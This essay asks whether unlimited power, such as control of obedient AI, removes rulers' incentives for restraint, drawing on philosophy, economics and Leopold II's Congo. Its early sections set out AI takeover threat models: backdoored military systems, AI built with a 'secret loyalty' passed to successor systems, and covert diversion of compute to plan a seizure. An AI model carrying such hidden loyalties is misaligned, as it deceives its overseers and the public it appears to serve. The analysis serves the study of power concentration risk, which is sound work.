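# Whether Unlimited Power Weakens the Incentives for Generosity and Restraint

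## The question, the terms and the two main answers

Someone with limited power over other people usually has selfish reasons to treat them well. An employer needs staff to turn up, and a king needs taxes and soldiers. Both also have rivals who could exploit their people's discontent. What happens to generosity and restraint when those reasons disappear? Writers once asked this about kings and tyrants. It is now a practical question for people who study artificial intelligence (AI), because an AI that obeyed one person and could do the work of a whole population would free that person from needing anyone else.

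One answer is that the powerful treat people well mostly because they need them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures have stayed in line with human interests only because they could not thrive without human participation. If machines replace that participation, institutions can keep growing whether or not people flourish. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, argues that even a cynical government has reason to look after its citizens, because healthy and happy people work better, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. If AI companies supplied nearly all of the state's revenue, the government would lose that reason.

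But power also removes selfish reasons for treating people badly. Autocrats censor newspapers and torture dissidents partly to stay in office. As 80,000 Hours concedes, a ruler certain to stay for ever would have no rational use for either, although spite and fanatical ideology would remain. Similarly, a greedy landowner exploits peasants because their grain is worth something to him, but an owner of machines that already produce more than he could ever use gains very little by exploiting anyone.

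So unlimited power removes the instrumental reasons for harming people as well as for helping them, leaving only what the ruler wants for its own sake. That might be goodwill, ill will, an ideology, a desire for deference, or little that concerns other people. Indifference matters more than it seems to, because a ruler with no motive to torture anyone may also have no motive to feed anyone. People who own nothing and whose labour nobody wants would depend on gifts to survive.

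### The terms

*Unchecked power* is power that no other person or institution can block, punish or remove. *Secure power* is unchecked power whose holder also has no reason to fear losing it. Much of the argument depends on this difference. A dictator who has abolished the courts and the parliament may still fear a coup by the palace guard. Probably no ruler has ever held fully secure power, since all of them could at least fall ill and die.

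*Restraint* means not harming or exploiting others when one could. *Generosity* means giving something up for the good of others. A ruler can show great restraint and no generosity, like the indifferent ruler above.

An *instrumental reason* to treat others well is one that serves one's own ends. *Intrinsic concern* is caring about others for their own sake. Suppose two landlords each mend a broken boiler within the day. The first does it because a cold tenant will move out, and an empty flat earns nothing. The second does it because she doesn't like to think of the tenant shivering. While tenants are scarce, an observer couldn't tell the two landlords apart. If twenty people then start applying for every flat, the first landlord loses that reason and makes repairs more slowly, while the second carries on as before.

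More power can also lead someone to treat others better. A third landlord neglects the boiler because he is behind on his mortgage. If he inherits a fortune, he may well fix it. The question is therefore hard to settle by observation, because kindness from people who need something and harshness from people under pressure are both weak evidence of whether they care.

### How a small group could come to hold such power

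*Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than any human at nearly all tasks. *Obedient AI* is AI built to do what its controller intends rather than act on its own moral values. A reasonable argument for obedience is that if developers try to give an AI good values and get them slightly wrong, the AI may resist correction, whereas an obedient AI lets them fix the mistake. But an obedient AI also does whatever its controller wants, good or bad.

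Present systems fall between the two. The AI company Anthropic publishes a "constitution" that sets out how its model Claude should behave. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, quotes its instruction that Claude refuse to "help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even when the request comes from Anthropic. This instruction departs from pure obedience, but it protects outsiders only as long as the people who train the model keep it in place.

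Tom Davidson, who studies AI-enabled seizures of power at the research group Forethought, laid out the danger in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, recalled the saying that "no person rules alone". A dictator cannot personally collect the taxes or hold all the guns, and so has to care what a fairly large number of collectors and soldiers think. Obedient AI that did those jobs would end the dependence. Davidson distinguishes three routes to power:

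- a military coup, in which someone gains illegitimate control of the existing armed forces, perhaps through a technical backdoor;
- "self-built hard power", in which a group uses AI to create its own weapons and economic might and then overthrows the government;
- "autocratisation", in which an elected leader dismantles the checks on the office, as Hugo Chávez did in Venezuela.

None of the three is new. Davidson counts more than 200 successful coups in the second half of the twentieth century, though few were in anything close to a mature democracy. AI adds a way to seize power with very few accomplices, and Davidson expects the process to begin inside an AI company. In this scenario, AI systems at some point become able to do the company's own research. The first company to reach that point speeds up, and a small lead becomes a large one. It also no longer needs its hundreds of human researchers,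 any of whom might have noticed and reported tampering. One person at the top could then order the AI researchers to build the next system to that person's specifications, which could include a *secret loyalty*. The system would seem to serve everybody while working for one person, and would pass the same loyalty on to the later systems that run factories, ministries and weapons. Davidson estimates that even without such tampering, an executive who secretly diverted 1% of the company's computing power could put the equivalent of a million very able people to work on plans for taking over.

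This picture still holds, with some changes of emphasis. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) observes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for a couple of years. She argues that this gap is small only while progress keeps its ordinary pace. Once AI greatly accelerates AI research, the same few months could separate one company's system from another that is vastly more powerful. A few companies already dominate the supply of AI hardware. According to *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors.

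In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous nonplus (2026) estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what its controllers intend. More than half of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic leader who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes in which a company's leader takes control come to only about 8%, mainly because the company would have to get past its own government, which can see the threat growing and has the means to stop it. These figures combine gut estimates with a simple model that is itself based on gut estimates, so the ranking of the routes is probably more reliable than the percentages.

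This could also happen without a plot. Rose Hadshar, also of Forethought, warned in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded in December 2025, that more gradual changes could leave a small elite in effective control of the world's political and economic decisions. In a scenario described by 80,000 Hours, wages fall as AI replaces workers, wealth collects around whoever owns the best systems, and ordinary people come to depend on AI advisers that favour the companies that made them, though elections might continue throughout.

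### The debate between Herd and cousin_it

In 2026, two writers on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, discussed what would happen next. One was Seth Herd, who writes there about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend. The other uses the name cousin_it. They had disagreed several times in comment threads and decided to have a proper debate.

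They used an unusual protocol in which each privately sent the other a draft statement, revised it to strengthen it against the other's, and sent it again. They did this for about ten rounds over roughly a month, until both were willing to publish, still in disagreement. The advantage over an ordinary exchange of posts is that each could address the other's objections before publishing. They could also clear up misunderstandings along the way, although the discussion afterwards showed that some remained.

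cousin_it concludes that a ruler with obedient AI would probably treat everyone else badly. In the past, subjects have usually fared worse as power over them became more absolute and less accountable, and a ruler who needs nothing from people can neglect them, remake them or replace them. If the only choice is between AI for a few and AI for many, cousin_it thinks the second has a much better chance of ending well.

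Herd concludes that one person with secure power and an obedient superintelligence would probably bring about a good future, possibly a near-ideal one, after a transition that might be rough. Herd's reasons are that most people are *net prosocial* (on balance, they wish others more good than harm) and that the fear and competition that made past rulers cruel would fade. Herd even expects secure power to improve its holder over time, but puts the chance of a truly horrible ruler at 1–10% and calls concentrated power, at most, the least bad practical option.

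cousin_it and Herd disagree about evidence as much as about human nature. cousin_it thinks the extreme imbalances of power in the past are the closest available comparison, so an honest forecast starts from them. Herd replies that no past ruler was ever safe, well informed and free of material need all at once, so the historical record shows what power does under threat and scarcity. Both views are reasonable for a situation that has never occurred. But Herd's reply also means that history can't do much to support the hopeful forecast, which then has to rest mainly on psychology, where Herd admits that the support is indirect.

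The two reach different conclusions but share several views. Both think it fairly likely that the first very powerful AI will follow instructions and that few people will control it. Both would prefer that nobody build such AI, or that developers build AI that acts on moral values instead of simply obeying. Herd doubts that either will happen and defends concentrated power as a fallback. After publication, Herd said that the two had largely been making separate points, one against handing AI to an elite and the other against handing everyone an AI capable of seizing the world, and that both warnings could be right.

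### What "catastrophe" might mean

Whether absolute power would bring catastrophe depends on what the word covers, and it can cover at least four quite different outcomes.

The simplest outcome is extinction, in which everyone outside the ruler's circle dies or dies out. A ruler could cause this deliberately or through neglect, even if AI is obedient and never escapes control to kill its makers. cousin_it raises the possibility that a ruler with resources to spare for favourite creatures might design new ones and discard the imperfect people who already exist.

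Most people picture large-scale cruelty when they hear the word "tyrant". 80,000 Hours gives the example of the Khmer Rouge, who murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. A ruler with advanced technology could do such things to more people and for longer, and no neighbouring army would stop the ruler.

A lasting mediocre future is harder to picture because nobody in it has to be miserable. The ruler settles on one view of how people should live, and that view stays in place. This is called *lock-in*, a state of affairs that the people in control can make last indefinitely. 80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians as permanent policy. People would mainly lose what they might have discovered or become, so they might never notice the loss.

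The last is a comfortable life without self-government. People are rich, healthy and mostly left alone, but they have no say in anything important. Herd imagines subjects obliged to celebrate a weekly holiday in the ruler's honour, perhaps for a thousand years, and considers such demands minor if life is otherwise close to utopia. Kulveit and colleagues, by contrast, count the permanent disempowerment of humanity as an existential catastrophe in itself. They mean a gradual loss of influence to AI-driven systems, which requires no human ruler, but people who have lost their say may not care much whether one person still has power.

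People who disagree about absolute power often have different items from this list in mind. Herd calls a future good if both the people living in it and most thoughtful people today would approve of it. By that standard, a happy population locked into a set of traditional values counts as fairly good. Someone who thinks self-government matters in its own right could accept all of Herd's predictions and still call the result a disaster. cousin_it sometimes leans that way, for instance when valuing small-scale resistance to power and "plain old self-reliance".

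Much of the disagreement is still about facts. In the discussion that followed the debate, cousin_it predicted "competition at the top and impoverishment at the bottom", with several rulers using up their resources fighting one another. Herd was mostly thinking of a single ruler with no rivals left, who could make everyone rich at trivial expense. These forecasts describe different worlds, and redefining "catastrophe" would not reconcile them.

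## Philosophers on whether justice needs rough equality of power

Long before anyone could imagine an obedient AI, philosophers asked what would be left of justice if one person had nothing to fear from the rest. They mostly wanted to know what justice is and why anyone should care about it, so they used fanciful examples such as a magic ring and a race of feeble creatures. But these examples remove the instrumental reasons for restraint more completely than any real reign has.

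### Glaucon's ring

The best-known version is in Plato's *Republic*, Book II, from the fourth century BC. Glaucon, a young man talking with Socrates, makes the case against justice as strongly as he can, although he says that he doesn't believe it himself. His argument runs like this:

1. Doing wrong to others is good for the person who does it, and suffering wrong is bad.
2. The harm of suffering wrong is greater than the benefit of doing it.
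3. Most people can't do the one and escape the other, so they agree to do neither. Law and justice begin with that agreement.
4. Justice is therefore a compromise between the best life, which is to do wrong and get away with it, and the worst, which is to suffer wrong with no means of revenge.
5. Anyone with the power to live the best life would be mad to make the agreement.

Glaucon then tells the story of a shepherd in the service of the king of Lydia who climbs into a chasm after an earthquake and takes a gold ring from a corpse. When he turns the setting towards his palm, he becomes invisible. He gets himself sent to court as a messenger, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne. Glaucon imagines two such rings, one worn by a just man and the other by an unjust man. He predicts that both would rob, kill and sleep with whomever they pleased, and concludes that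 nobody is just by choice.

The numbered steps describe what a selfish person would do. The story of the ring is meant to show that everyone is selfish, but it concerns one shepherd, and what Glaucon says about the just man is a guess. One invisible person who left other people's goods alone would disprove the claim about everyone, though it might still be true of most people, or of people who seek thrones. The shepherd also starts out poor and can gain a kingdom by murder, so even a wholly selfish ring-wearer might do less harm once he was king than while he was seeking the throne.

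Socrates' reply takes up most of the dialogue. He divides the soul into reason, appetite and spirit, the part that gets angry and wants honour. In a just person, each part does its own work and reason governs. Injustice is conflict among the parts, and Book IV compares it to disease because unjust acts ruin the soul as unhealthy habits ruin the body. Someone who could get away with anything would therefore still be harmed by doing wrong.

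In Book IX Socrates applies this to the tyrant, whom he considers the most miserable of men. Much of his misery is fear. Socrates asks Glaucon to imagine a rich man who owns fifty slaves. In the city the owner has nothing to fear from them, because all the other citizens would help him. If a god carried the whole household off into the wilderness, the owner would be terrified, and would have to flatter his slaves and promise them their freedom. The tyrant is always in that position. But this part of the reply works only while power is insecure. An owner with guards who never tired or changed sides would be as safe in the wilderness as in the city.

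The rest of Socrates' reply doesn't depend on fear. The tyrant's appetites grow as he feeds them, so he always feels poor, and he has flatterers instead of friends. A wrongdoer who escapes detection only gets worse. By Book X, Socrates believes he has shown that the soul should act justly with or without the ring.

*Plato's Ethics and Politics in The Republic*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that by happiness (*eudaimonia* in Greek) Socrates means a person's objective success in life. A tyrant who feels happy is therefore not a counterexample to Socrates' argument, just as a man who feels well but has an undiscovered tumour is not healthy. Socrates also explains why the tyrant might feel happy, comparing him to someone who climbs from the bottom to the middle and, never having seen the top, thinks he has reached it.

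He may be right about what is good for the tyrant, but his reply gives weak grounds for expecting restraint, because a harm that a ruler neither feels nor believes in won't change what the ruler does. The philosopher David Sachs pointed out another gap in 1963. Socrates answered Glaucon's question about robbery and murder by defending an orderly soul, without showing that someone with such a soul would avoid those acts. A calm, disciplined ruler might clear a province of its inhabitants to make room for a telescope, with no apparent inner conflict. Plato would answer that a ruler whose reason has been properly educated knows what is good and would not want to do this. That may be so, but then the good behaviour comes from the education, which the ring-wearer may not have had.

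### Hobbes and the man nobody can kill

Thomas Hobbes, who wrote *Leviathan* (1651) in the aftermath of the English civil war, relied on fear to restrain people. In chapter 13 he says that people are roughly equal in the respect that matters most, since "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger.

Hobbes derives war from this equality. People of similar ability have similar hopes of getting what they want, and when two of them want the same thing they become enemies. Each knows this about the other, so each has a reason to strike first. Hobbes concludes that where people have no common power over them, there is no law and "nothing can be unjust". But the same equality also gives everyone a reason to stop fighting, since nobody can expect to win. Each person does better to give up the right to take whatever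 he can, if the others do the same, and to accept a sovereign who enforces the agreement.

If a ruler's cooks, guards and doctors were all obedient machines, the ruler would be safe from both poisoners and mobs. Such a ruler would have no reason to join the peace Hobbes describes, because the ruler would already have the safety it offers. The subjects would have every reason to submit but nothing to offer in exchange for good treatment.

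In chapter 31 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes writes that if any man had possessed irresistible power, there would have been no reason for him not to rule everybody at his own discretion. He thinks God's right to afflict people rests on such power, not on his having created them. He is more reassuring about human kings, arguing that a king can't be rich or safe if his subjects are poor and weak, but this argument assumes that the king needs his subjects.

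Still, an invulnerable ruler who has no reason to make peace may also have little reason to fight. Hobbes lists three causes of quarrel: gain, distrust and glory. Secure power and limitless wealth would remove most of the ruler's motive to fight for gain or out of distrust, but not the desire for glory. Hobbes's premises therefore give some support to Herd as well as to cousin_it, and the ruler's behavior would depend a good deal on how the ruler likes to be admired.

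### Hume's weaker creatures

David Hume agreed that justice exists because it is useful, but he also thought people have some real kindness. In *Of Justice*, the third section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he tests the claim about usefulness by imagining changes to the conditions of life, one at a time. He uses "justice" mainly to mean rules about property and promises.

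Hume argues that if nature supplied everyone with everything they could want, nobody would bother to divide things into mine and yours, just as nobody claims to own the air. If people cared as much about strangers as about themselves, they would have no use for contracts or boundary stones. At the other extreme, the survivors of a shipwreck may grab whatever will save them, and a good man who falls among ruffians has to arm himself with any sword he can find. Ordinary life lies between these extremes. Goods are scarce but work can produce more of them, and people who favour themselves and their friends can still learn the advantages of fair dealing. Philosophers call these conditions, together with a rough equality of strength, the *circumstances of justice*.

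In another thought experiment, Hume imagines a rational species living among humans but so much weaker in body and mind that it could never resist them or make them feel its resentment, however badly they provoked it. He thinks humans would be "bound, by the laws of humanity, to give gentle usage to these creatures", but strictly speaking would owe them no justice, and the creatures could have no rights or property against them. The two species would not form a society, which requires some degree of equality, because humans would have absolute command and the creatures could only obey. The creatures would have to give up at once anything humans wanted, and would keep their possessions only by permission. Only compassion and kindness would check humans' "lawless will". Since using this power would never cause humans any inconvenience, rules of justice would serve no purpose and would never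 take hold.

Hume would still call cruelty a vice, but he thinks the creatures' safety would depend entirely on intrinsic concern. John Stuart Mill and Philip Pettit have objected to that kind of dependence even under a kind master. Hume offers three real cases, which differ in how much protection this concern gives. They include animals and the native peoples of America. Europeans' superiority, he writes, "tempted us to imagine ourselves on the same footing" towards the native peoples, and Europeans then threw off the restraints of justice "and even of humanity". This is awkward for Hume, because he expected humanity to keep restraining people after justice had stopped.

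Hume's other case is women, whom men in many nations had reduced to something like slavery. He says men have the force to keep this up only while they stay united, and women usually manage to win some of them over. Hume was too optimistic about the result, since a married woman in the Britain of his day could own very little in her own name. Still, the strong in his example were a coalition that the weak could break up. Others might win over the family and friends of a ruler served by obedient machines, but that ruler's power would not depend on keeping a coalition together.

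Such a ruler would have unlimited plenty as well as unlimited strength, so two of Hume's conditions would fail at once. Hume expects that in a world of abundance every social virtue except justice would flourish and "receive tenfold encrease", which is close to Herd's view. But his abundance belongs to everybody, so a man whose fruit is taken can pick another. If one person owns all the trees, everyone else has to ask for fruit. The owner can give it while giving up very little, but nobody has a claim to it.

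### Morality as a bargain

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls kept Hume's circumstances of justice, including the condition that no one is strong enough to dominate the rest. David Gauthier went further in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) and tried to derive morality from bargaining between people who care only about their own ends. In theories of this type, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a rational person will keep a contract when others are also rational and agreement is possible and beneficial.

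Gauthier's rule for dividing the benefits has a precise form. Each party has a starting point, which is what they would get without cooperating, and a claim, which is the most they could get from cooperating without leaving the other worse off. Any settlement requires concessions, and Gauthier measures each one as a fraction:

(claim − settlement) ÷ (claim − starting point)

The right settlement makes the largest fraction of possible gain that either party concedes as small as possible. Suppose that a landowner alone can grow 100 sacks of grain, a labourer alone can grow 2, and together they can grow 110. Cooperation adds 8 sacks, so the landowner can claim up to 108 and the labourer up to 10. If sacks measure well-being, the rule gives the landowner 104 and the labourer 6, and each concedes half of what they might have gained. If the landowner then gets a machine that does the labourer's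 work for nothing, the landowner alone can grow 110. Together they grow 112, the same as they would apart, so there is no gain to divide and the rule no longer applies.

Gauthier has a separate constraint that would stop the landowner from also taking the labourer's field. Nobody may improve their starting point by making others worse off than they would have been without them. To show why selfish people would accept this, he tells a story about masters who offer to put away their whips if their slaves will go on serving voluntarily. Both sides seem to gain, since whipping takes effort, but once the whips have gone, the former slaves see no reason to go on serving. Gauthier concludes that agreements reached under threat don't last, so anyone who wants willing partners must begin on fair terms. This is a good argument for a master who needs willing partners, but it is weaker for one whose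 mechanical overseers can keep up the threat with almost no effort on his part.

Gauthier accepted that animals and people with the most severe disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual advantage. Brian Barry, in *Theories of Justice* (1989), considered this a reason to reject such a morality. People ordinarily think that justice matters most where power is very unequal, but a theory of mutual advantage does not require it there. Barry argued instead for justice as impartiality, meaning rules that everyone could reasonably accept whatever their strength. A review of Barry's work in the *London Review of Books* contrasts this ideal, which does not depend on existing powers, with the view that Glaucon reported.

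Defenders of justice as mutual advantage have a partial answer. *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, a paper that builds on Peter Vanderschraaf's book *Strategic Justice*, distinguishes the charge that such a theory cannot protect vulnerable people from the charge that it doesn't guarantee their protection. One example is enough to refute the first charge, and Vanderschraaf provides one. Capable people who need one another can refuse to deal with anyone who mistreats the helpless, so mistreating them means losing the benefits of cooperation. The example doesn't answer the second charge. It also requires several capable people who depend on each other, so it doesn't apply to a ruler who depends on nobody and whom others can't restrain by refusing to deal.

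Barry seems to be right about what "justice" means. A ruler who starves people because they are useless to him wrongs them, whether or not they could ever have bargained with him. But a correct theory of why the ruler is unjust doesn't give him a reason to stop. Barry was aware of this and relied on a motive that T. M. Scanlon had described, the desire to be able to justify one's conduct to other people. Many people have that desire, but it is unclear whether it lasts in someone from whom nobody can demand a justification.

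### Pets and farm animals

Human power over animals is nearly complete. Animals can't sue, strike or conspire against people, and no revolt by them would succeed. How people treat them therefore tests how well kindness works when those who depend on it can't enforce it.

The results are extremely uneven. People pay for surgery on their dogs and grieve when the dogs die. People also slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, most of them chickens, according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, and intensive farms raise a large share of these. People who love their dogs often eat pigs, though a sow is probably about as clever as a dog and, on many farms, spends much of her pregnancy in a crate too narrow for her to turn round.

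Affection is the most obvious difference. The owner knows the dog as an individual and has room in the house for one or two. Cost is another, since close confinement makes meat and eggs cheaper. It can't be the whole explanation, because many rich people buy the cheap eggs and many poor people pay vets' bills. The saving would not sway someone who could easily afford better eggs unless they cared very little about the hen.

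Visibility matters too. Farms keep hens in closed sheds far from the shops, and several American states have passed laws against undercover filming on farms, which suggests producers expect customers to mind what they see. In 2018 about 63% of Californian voters backed a measure that banned the sale of eggs from caged hens, at a time when most American laying hens lived in cages. Many of those voters must have been buying the eggs they voted to ban. They had some concern for hens, but acted on it only when they voted.

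Pets aren't a wholly comforting example either. Breeders have responded to owners' taste for flat faces by producing pugs and bulldogs with faces so flat that many of the dogs struggle to breathe, even though their owners love them. This is a small precedent for cousin_it's worry that a ruler might remake people to suit himself.

The comparison with farm animals may only partly apply to human subjects. Farm animals suffer because their bodies are useful, and they can't protect themselves by withholding that usefulness, as workers can by striking. A ruler with machines would have no such use for people, so wild animals may be the closer comparison. People mostly leave wild animals alone until they want the land.

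Human subjects can also speak and plead, and the ruler will have grown up among them. The lecture notes *Contractualism on animals* explain that contract theories seem to leave animals out because animals are not rational agents. That reason does not apply to powerless people, who are still rational agents. Most people also believe that strangers count for far more than chickens.

But slave owners and colonists could talk to the people they mistreated, and many still persuaded themselves that those people counted for less. A large population would make this worse, because nobody can feel affection for more than a few hundred individuals. Among billions, nearly everyone would be as remote from the ruler as a farmed hen is from a shopper. The comparison suggests that the ruler's own circle would do very well. For everyone else, much would depend on whether the ruler thought about them at all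 and whether they were in the way of something the ruler wanted.

### Madison and Acton

Constitutional writers concluded from doubts like these that people should not rely on a ruler's kindness. James Madison's *Federalist* 51, a newspaper essay of February 1788, urged New Yorkers to ratify the new American constitution. "If men were angels, no government would be necessary," Madison wrote, and if angels governed, nobody would need to control the government. Because people are not angels, he argued, a constitution must enable the government to control the governed and then oblige it to control itself. He considered elections the main safeguard. As a further precaution, he proposed dividing power among separate branches and giving the people in each a personal motive to resist the others, so that their ambitions would keep one another in check.

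Madison thus uses instrumental reasons deliberately, and he knows they depend on the strong being insecure. Near the end of the essay he observes that without a government even the strong are uncertain of their position, so they come to accept one that protects the weak as well as themselves. He expects the stronger factions in a republic to reason the same way. Hobbes relies on the same premise, but it would no longer hold for someone who controlled obedient machines. Rival officials would then have little means of resisting that person.

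The most famous sentence on the subject, "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely," comes from a quarrel about how to write history. Lord Acton, a Catholic historian, had written a critical review of a history of the papacy by Mandell Creighton, an Anglican priest. In a letter of 5 April 1887, printed in the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*, Acton objected to Creighton's view that historians should judge popes and kings with a presumption in their favour. Acton thought the presumption should go against them and grow with their power. No court could try such people while they lived, so he held that historians' judgement had to make up for it.

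People who quote Acton's line that "power tends to corrupt" usually drop "tends to". They also leave out his next claim, that great men are "almost always bad men" even when they have only influence and no authority. Acton therefore seems to believe both that bad men are more likely to become great and that authority makes them worse. His main targets were the popes of the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, who built up the Inquisition with its own tribunals, officials and laws. He also condemned Elizabeth I, who he had heard asked a jailer to murder Mary, Queen of Scots, and William III, who ordered the destruction of a Scottish clan, and would have hanged them both.

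Acton's examples are thin evidence about secure power, because he picked them to make a moral point and none of these people was safe. One passage in the letter even points to a different cause. Acton says the Church refused Luther's reasonable demands in 1517 because its defenders feared the whole fabric of authority would crumble if they gave way. They feared losing power, and his examples can't separate the effects of that fear from those of power itself, which psychologists have since tried to do in the laboratory. Herbert Butterfield noted in *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931) that the maxim could excuse a ruler as easily as condemn one, because if power corrupts whoever holds it, the holder looks partly like a victim.

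Creighton's reply is less famous but more relevant to equality of power. He conceded several points and agreed that the morality of men in power is almost always lower than that of ordinary people, but added that there is usually some level below which they can't sink with impunity. He also thought the Inquisition had come from a clear ideal of society that most people at the time shared, which is a different danger from greed or fear. He asked whether the tolerance of his own day was a virtue in the people who practised it, or only "a recognition of a necessity arising from an equilibrium of parties". He suspected it was usually the second, and said he was not quite sure how some of his liberal contemporaries would treat him if they were in the majority.

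## Rulers who depend on their subjects and rulers who do not

Creighton suspected that people are tolerant mostly when nobody is strong enough to be intolerant. Two modern theories of government similarly explain why a ruler with no kindness might still keep the peace and dig wells. Simple arithmetic shows what happens when that ruler no longer needs anyone.

### Olson's stationary bandit

In the 1920s warlords controlled much of China. They taxed people heavily and pocketed much of the money, yet the subjects of one warlord, Feng Yu-hsiang, apparently much preferred him to the bandits who robbed a place and moved on. The economist Mancur Olson explained this preference in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) without assuming that Feng was kind.

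A roving bandit takes everything, because the next gang will take whatever he leaves. Farmers who expect this grow very little. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out can take a share of every harvest, so he wants the farmers to go on planting. Suppose a village harvests 120 sacks of grain if he takes a third, but only 70 if he takes half, because the farmers give up on their poorer fields. He gets 40 sacks at the lower rate and 35 at the higher one, so self-interest is enough to make him stop at a third.

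His share also gives him a reason to improve the village. If an irrigation ditch costs him 10 sacks a year and adds 45 to the harvest, he collects 15 of the extra sacks and comes out ahead. If it would add only 24, he collects 8 and doesn't dig, even though the village as a whole would gain. In general, a ruler who takes a share *s* of output will spend an amount *c* on something that raises output by Δ*Y* only if

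*s* × Δ*Y* > *c*

A ruler who takes a third of the harvest gains from spending a sack of grain only if it adds more than three sacks to the harvest. Olson compares such a ruler to a rancher who makes sure that his cattle have water. Olson thinks an elected majority would tax less than an autocrat, because its members also earn their living in the economy that high taxes damage.

The argument applies only to a ruler who wants revenue and expects to be there for later harvests. In Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), the economist Tyler Cowen objects that stationary bandits such as Stalin and Mao did not behave like profit-maximisers. Olson can answer part of this, since he says that autocrats harm their subjects most by pursuing armies, prestige and territory, and armies are funded by taxes. But Mao's Great Leap Forward starved tens of millions of the peasants who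 grew the state's grain, so a ruler with a grand enough project may ruin even people he needs.

If machines grow the warlord's grain, a healthier or better-fed villager adds almost nothing to his income, so he has no financial reason to dig a ditch for anyone. He also has little reason to enslave anyone. Olson observes that hunter-gatherers gain little by keeping slaves, since a captive can't gather enough beyond his own food to make guarding him worthwhile. The warlord might still gain from taking the villagers' land.

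### Paying ten supporters or a million

Olson mostly treats the ruler as one person facing a population. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues, in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), look instead at the people who keep the ruler in office. *Leopold II and the Selectorate* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2007) defines the *selectorate* as everyone who has some say in choosing the leader and some chance of sharing in the privileges of power. The *winning coalition* is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader must keep.

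Suppose a ruler can either divide $100 million a year among the winning coalition or spend it on clean water worth $300 to every inhabitant, supporters included. With a coalition of 10, each supporter would get $10 million in cash or $300 worth of water, so the ruler pays cash. With a coalition of 1,000,000, each would get $100 in cash or the same $300 worth of water, so he builds the waterworks. He can switch from cash to water without being any less selfish once the coalition exceeds about 333,000 supporters, which is the budget divided by the value of the water to each person.

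The ruler may not even have to pay his cronies the full $10 million each, because a supporter who helps a rival into power can't be sure of a place in the rival's coalition. If the rival picks 10 people at random from a selectorate of a million, the chance is 1 in 100,000, and few would give up a fortune for that. The ruler can therefore pay them much less and keep the rest. With a coalition of a million drawn from two million voters, the chance is one in two and supporters have less to lose, so they leave easily and the ruler has to spend nearly the whole budget to keep them content.

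An autocrat can spend the spare money on good works. Bueno de Mesquita names Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Deng Xiaoping of China as autocrats with a sense of civic duty. But he thinks such people are rare, and that most of those who mean well have bad ideas about how to help.

Obedient machines could shrink the coalition from ten people to none, leaving all the money for the ruler to spend freely. Government might not get even worse as a result. Small coalitions are bad for everyone else partly because the ruler has to pay the cronies, and this ruler would have none. With no coalition, the theory no longer predicts how the ruler would govern, because the only motives it includes are staying in office and having money to spend.

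### Leopold II in Belgium and in the Congo

cousin_it and Herd both cite Leopold II, King of the Belgians from 1865 to 1909. In Belgium he was a constitutional monarch, and his governments depended on an elected parliament. From 1885 to 1908 he was also the personal owner of the Congo Free State, a vast territory in central Africa that he never visited. Bueno de Mesquita calls this a nearly perfect natural experiment, because one man ruled two countries at once under different institutions.

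In Belgium, Leopold supported a large public works programme in 1886 to relieve unemployment. He also backed an 1889 law, progressive for its time, that banned the employment of children under twelve and limited older children to a twelve-hour day. In the Congo, his agents were already seizing ivory and labour, and after the invention of the pneumatic tyre they turned to rubber.

Lowes and Montero's *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* describes how Abir and Anversoise, two companies in which Leopold held a majority stake, collected rubber. An agent counted the men in each village and set every man a quota of about 4 kg of dried rubber a fortnight. The rubber came from wild vines, and as men used up the nearest ones they had to walk further. In one district they spent about ten days out of every fourteen in the forest. The companies recruited armed sentries from other regions so that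 they would be readier to use violence. These sentries flogged or killed men who fell short and held their relatives for ransom. In July 1902, one of the companies had 44 village chiefs in prison at a single post. Soldiers had to produce a human hand for every bullet they fired, to prove that they had not wasted it.

Nobody knows how many people died. Lowes and Montero repeat a common estimate of 10 million deaths between 1880 and 1920, about half the population. Roes (2010), in *Towards a History of Mass Violence in the Etat Indépendant du Congo*, describes one camp of historians that accepts a loss of about half and another that considers the early figures too crude to support any total and blames epidemics for much of the decline. Because early censuses were lacking, Sanderson, in *La démographie du Congo sous la colonisation belge*, worked backwards from the population of 1955. According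 to a passage quoted by the fact-checking site Lenz, he put the population at 10.5 to 15 million in 1885 and about 10 million in the 1920s, a fall of between half a million and five million. This range leaves out deaths that were offset by births, so it can't settle the number of victims. Roes also warns against treating disease as a separate cause, since hunger, exhaustion and the movement of troops and porters made the epidemics worse. *The Crime of the Congo* (2023) describes an ongoing dispute over whether the deaths amounted to genocide.

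People outside the Congo ended Leopold's rule. Missionaries and former officials reported the abuses they had seen, and from 1904 the British journalist Edmund Morel's Congo Reform Association made them an international scandal. A commission of inquiry published a critical report in 1905, and Belgium annexed the territory in 1908. In some districts the rubber system had already collapsed because the vines were exhausted. Annexation changed less than the reformers had hoped. Adam Hochschild writes in The New York Review of Books that the colonial government put 68,000 forced labourers and family members to work rebuilding a railway between 1923 and 1932, and that 7,700 of them died. Leopold's power over the Congolese was unchecked for two decades but never secure, because stronger countries and his own parliament could take it away.

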